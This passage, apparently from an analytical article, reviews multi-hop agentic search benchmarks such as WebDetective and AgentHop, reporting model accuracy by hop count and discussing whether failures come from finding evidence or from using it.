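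The filter could miss this shortcut. The prompt instructed GPT-4o-mini to say it could not answer if the document was insufficient. A model that applies this instruction strictly might decline because it can't confirm which church the question means, even though the remaining documents reveal the answer.

GPT-5's results fall steeply with the number of hops:

| Type of question | Number of questions | Exact match | Judged correct by a model |
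|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison, 2 hops | 471 | 76.2% | 88.1% |
| Comparison, 3 hops | 182 | 69.8% | 81.3% |
| Comparison, 4 hops | 64 | 26.6% | 45.3% |
| Chain, 2 hops | 393 | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| Chain, 3 hops | 111 | 33.3% | 42.3% |
| Chain, 4 hops | 84 | 22.6% | 39.3% |

GPT-5 scored 76.2% on two-hop comparisons and 22.6% on four-hop chains, but these questions differ in both type and length. Comparisons are easier to guess, and GPT-5 scored 28 points higher on two-hop comparisons than on two-hop chains. Length accounts for the fall within chains, from 48.4% with two hops to 22.6% with four.

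The lowest score also comes from only 84 questions, the four-hop chains. GPT-5 matched the reference answer on 19 of them, so the margin of error is about 9 points either way. The model that judged the answers accepted another 14, presumably because GPT-5 had worded them differently.

MuSiQue's *p<sup>k</sup>* formula can test whether length alone explains the fall. If GPT-5 gets each step right 70% of the time, its exact match should be about 49% for two hops, 34% for three and 24% for four, all within 1.5 points of its actual scores. But differences in wording affect only the final answer and shouldn't multiply with each step, so the judged scores are a fairer test. GPT-5's judged score on two-hop chains is 70%, from which the formula predicts 59% for three hops and 49% for four. It scored 42% and 39%, so the longer chains were harder than their extra steps alone would make them.

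One reason may be the wording of the questions. One question asks about the city of a football team, identified as the team against which a player at the University of California, Los Angeles, made his sixth game-winning kick. A model misread this and planned to look for the first team the player faced as a professional, and all its later searches followed from that mistake. A question that describes four steps in one sentence shows the model which path to follow only if the model can parse the sentence.

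GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 also failed in opposite ways. On four-hop chains, GPT-5 averaged 4.5 steps when it was right and 8.3 when it was wrong. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.2 steps when it was right and only 2.8 when it was wrong, so it often stopped too soon. The extra steps may not have caused GPT-5's errors, since an agent searches longer when it can't find what it needs.

You et al. attribute GPT-4o's poor results partly to how little it retrieved. It requested fewer than two documents per search on four-hop chains and scored 4.8%. But Grok-3 requested almost five and also scored 4.8%, so retrieving more documents was not enough.

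### Do real questions contain hints?

Song and colleagues write that the hints in older benchmarks are uncommon in real use, but they offer no data. People who have forgotten a film's title often describe its plot and actors, much as a BrowseComp question would. Someone who wants to know where a favourite author's husband grew up may ask exactly that, which spells out a two-hop path. A benchmark with hints can resemble many ordinary requests.

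"Who is the father of Kane Cornes?" is an ordinary request too, but it normally takes one lookup. WebDetective uses an altered Wikipedia in which Kane's page doesn't mention his father. An agent that reads the page could reasonably conclude that Wikipedia doesn't record the answer. Song and colleagues describe agents that found Chad's name and then gave up without opening his page. They count this as a failure, which it is in WebDetective, but giving up at that point might save time elsewhere.

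Some real tasks resemble the masked version. If a person's birth certificate is missing, a genealogist may have to identify the father from the records of other relatives, without knowing in advance which relative's records will help. WebDetective is a better test of this kind of investigation than of everyday search.

The size of the hints' effect is harder to determine. Tongyi-DeepResearch, an Alibaba search agent from 2025, answered only 18.5% of WebDetective's questions correctly. In *DeepResearch-9K* (2026), the same agent scored 71.3% on questions with up to two hops, although more than half of WebDetective's questions also have only two hops. Its score fell to 23.7% on longer chains with obscured names. The two benchmarks differ in their documents and in how they restrict the agent, so these scores can't isolate the effect of hints. A direct test would use the same questions, worded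 in all three styles, with the same masked pages.

### Newer agents

The WebDetective and AgenticRAGTracer scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they do not show the limits of current ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as state of the art in browsing, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports a score of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 in agentic search. Neither source shows how well these models would do without hints, or whether their remaining errors come from failing to find evidence or failing to use it.

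*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates finding information from using it, for somewhat earlier models. Its 1,011 multiple-choice questions are about computer science papers instead of Wikipedia. An agent starts from one paper and follows citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer. It has up to 20 turns and a budget of 30 points, and reading a section uses five points. The table shows overall accuracy and results for the questions that require two papers.

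| Model | Opened both papers | Correct after opening both | Correct on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 97.0% | 89.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.3% | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 85.5% | 77.5% |

These models had more trouble finding the papers than using them, the reverse of what Song and colleagues concluded. Newer models may be better at combining evidence, but the test also makes combining it easier, because there are only four options and one of the three wrong ones has no basis in any of the supplied papers. But the test also counts a paper as found if the agent opens any section, even one without the relevant passage. By a stricter measure that requires the right section, GPT-5.4 found the evidence in both papers only 45.4% of the time.

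As in WebDetective, models often answered correctly without reading the evidence. GPT-5.3 Codex, a related OpenAI model, answered 48.6% of the questions correctly with no tools, compared with 82.5% when it could search and read. The published rates also imply that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 were right on more than half of the questions for which they had not opened every necessary paper, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figure was about a third, partly because it more often ran out of tokens before answering.
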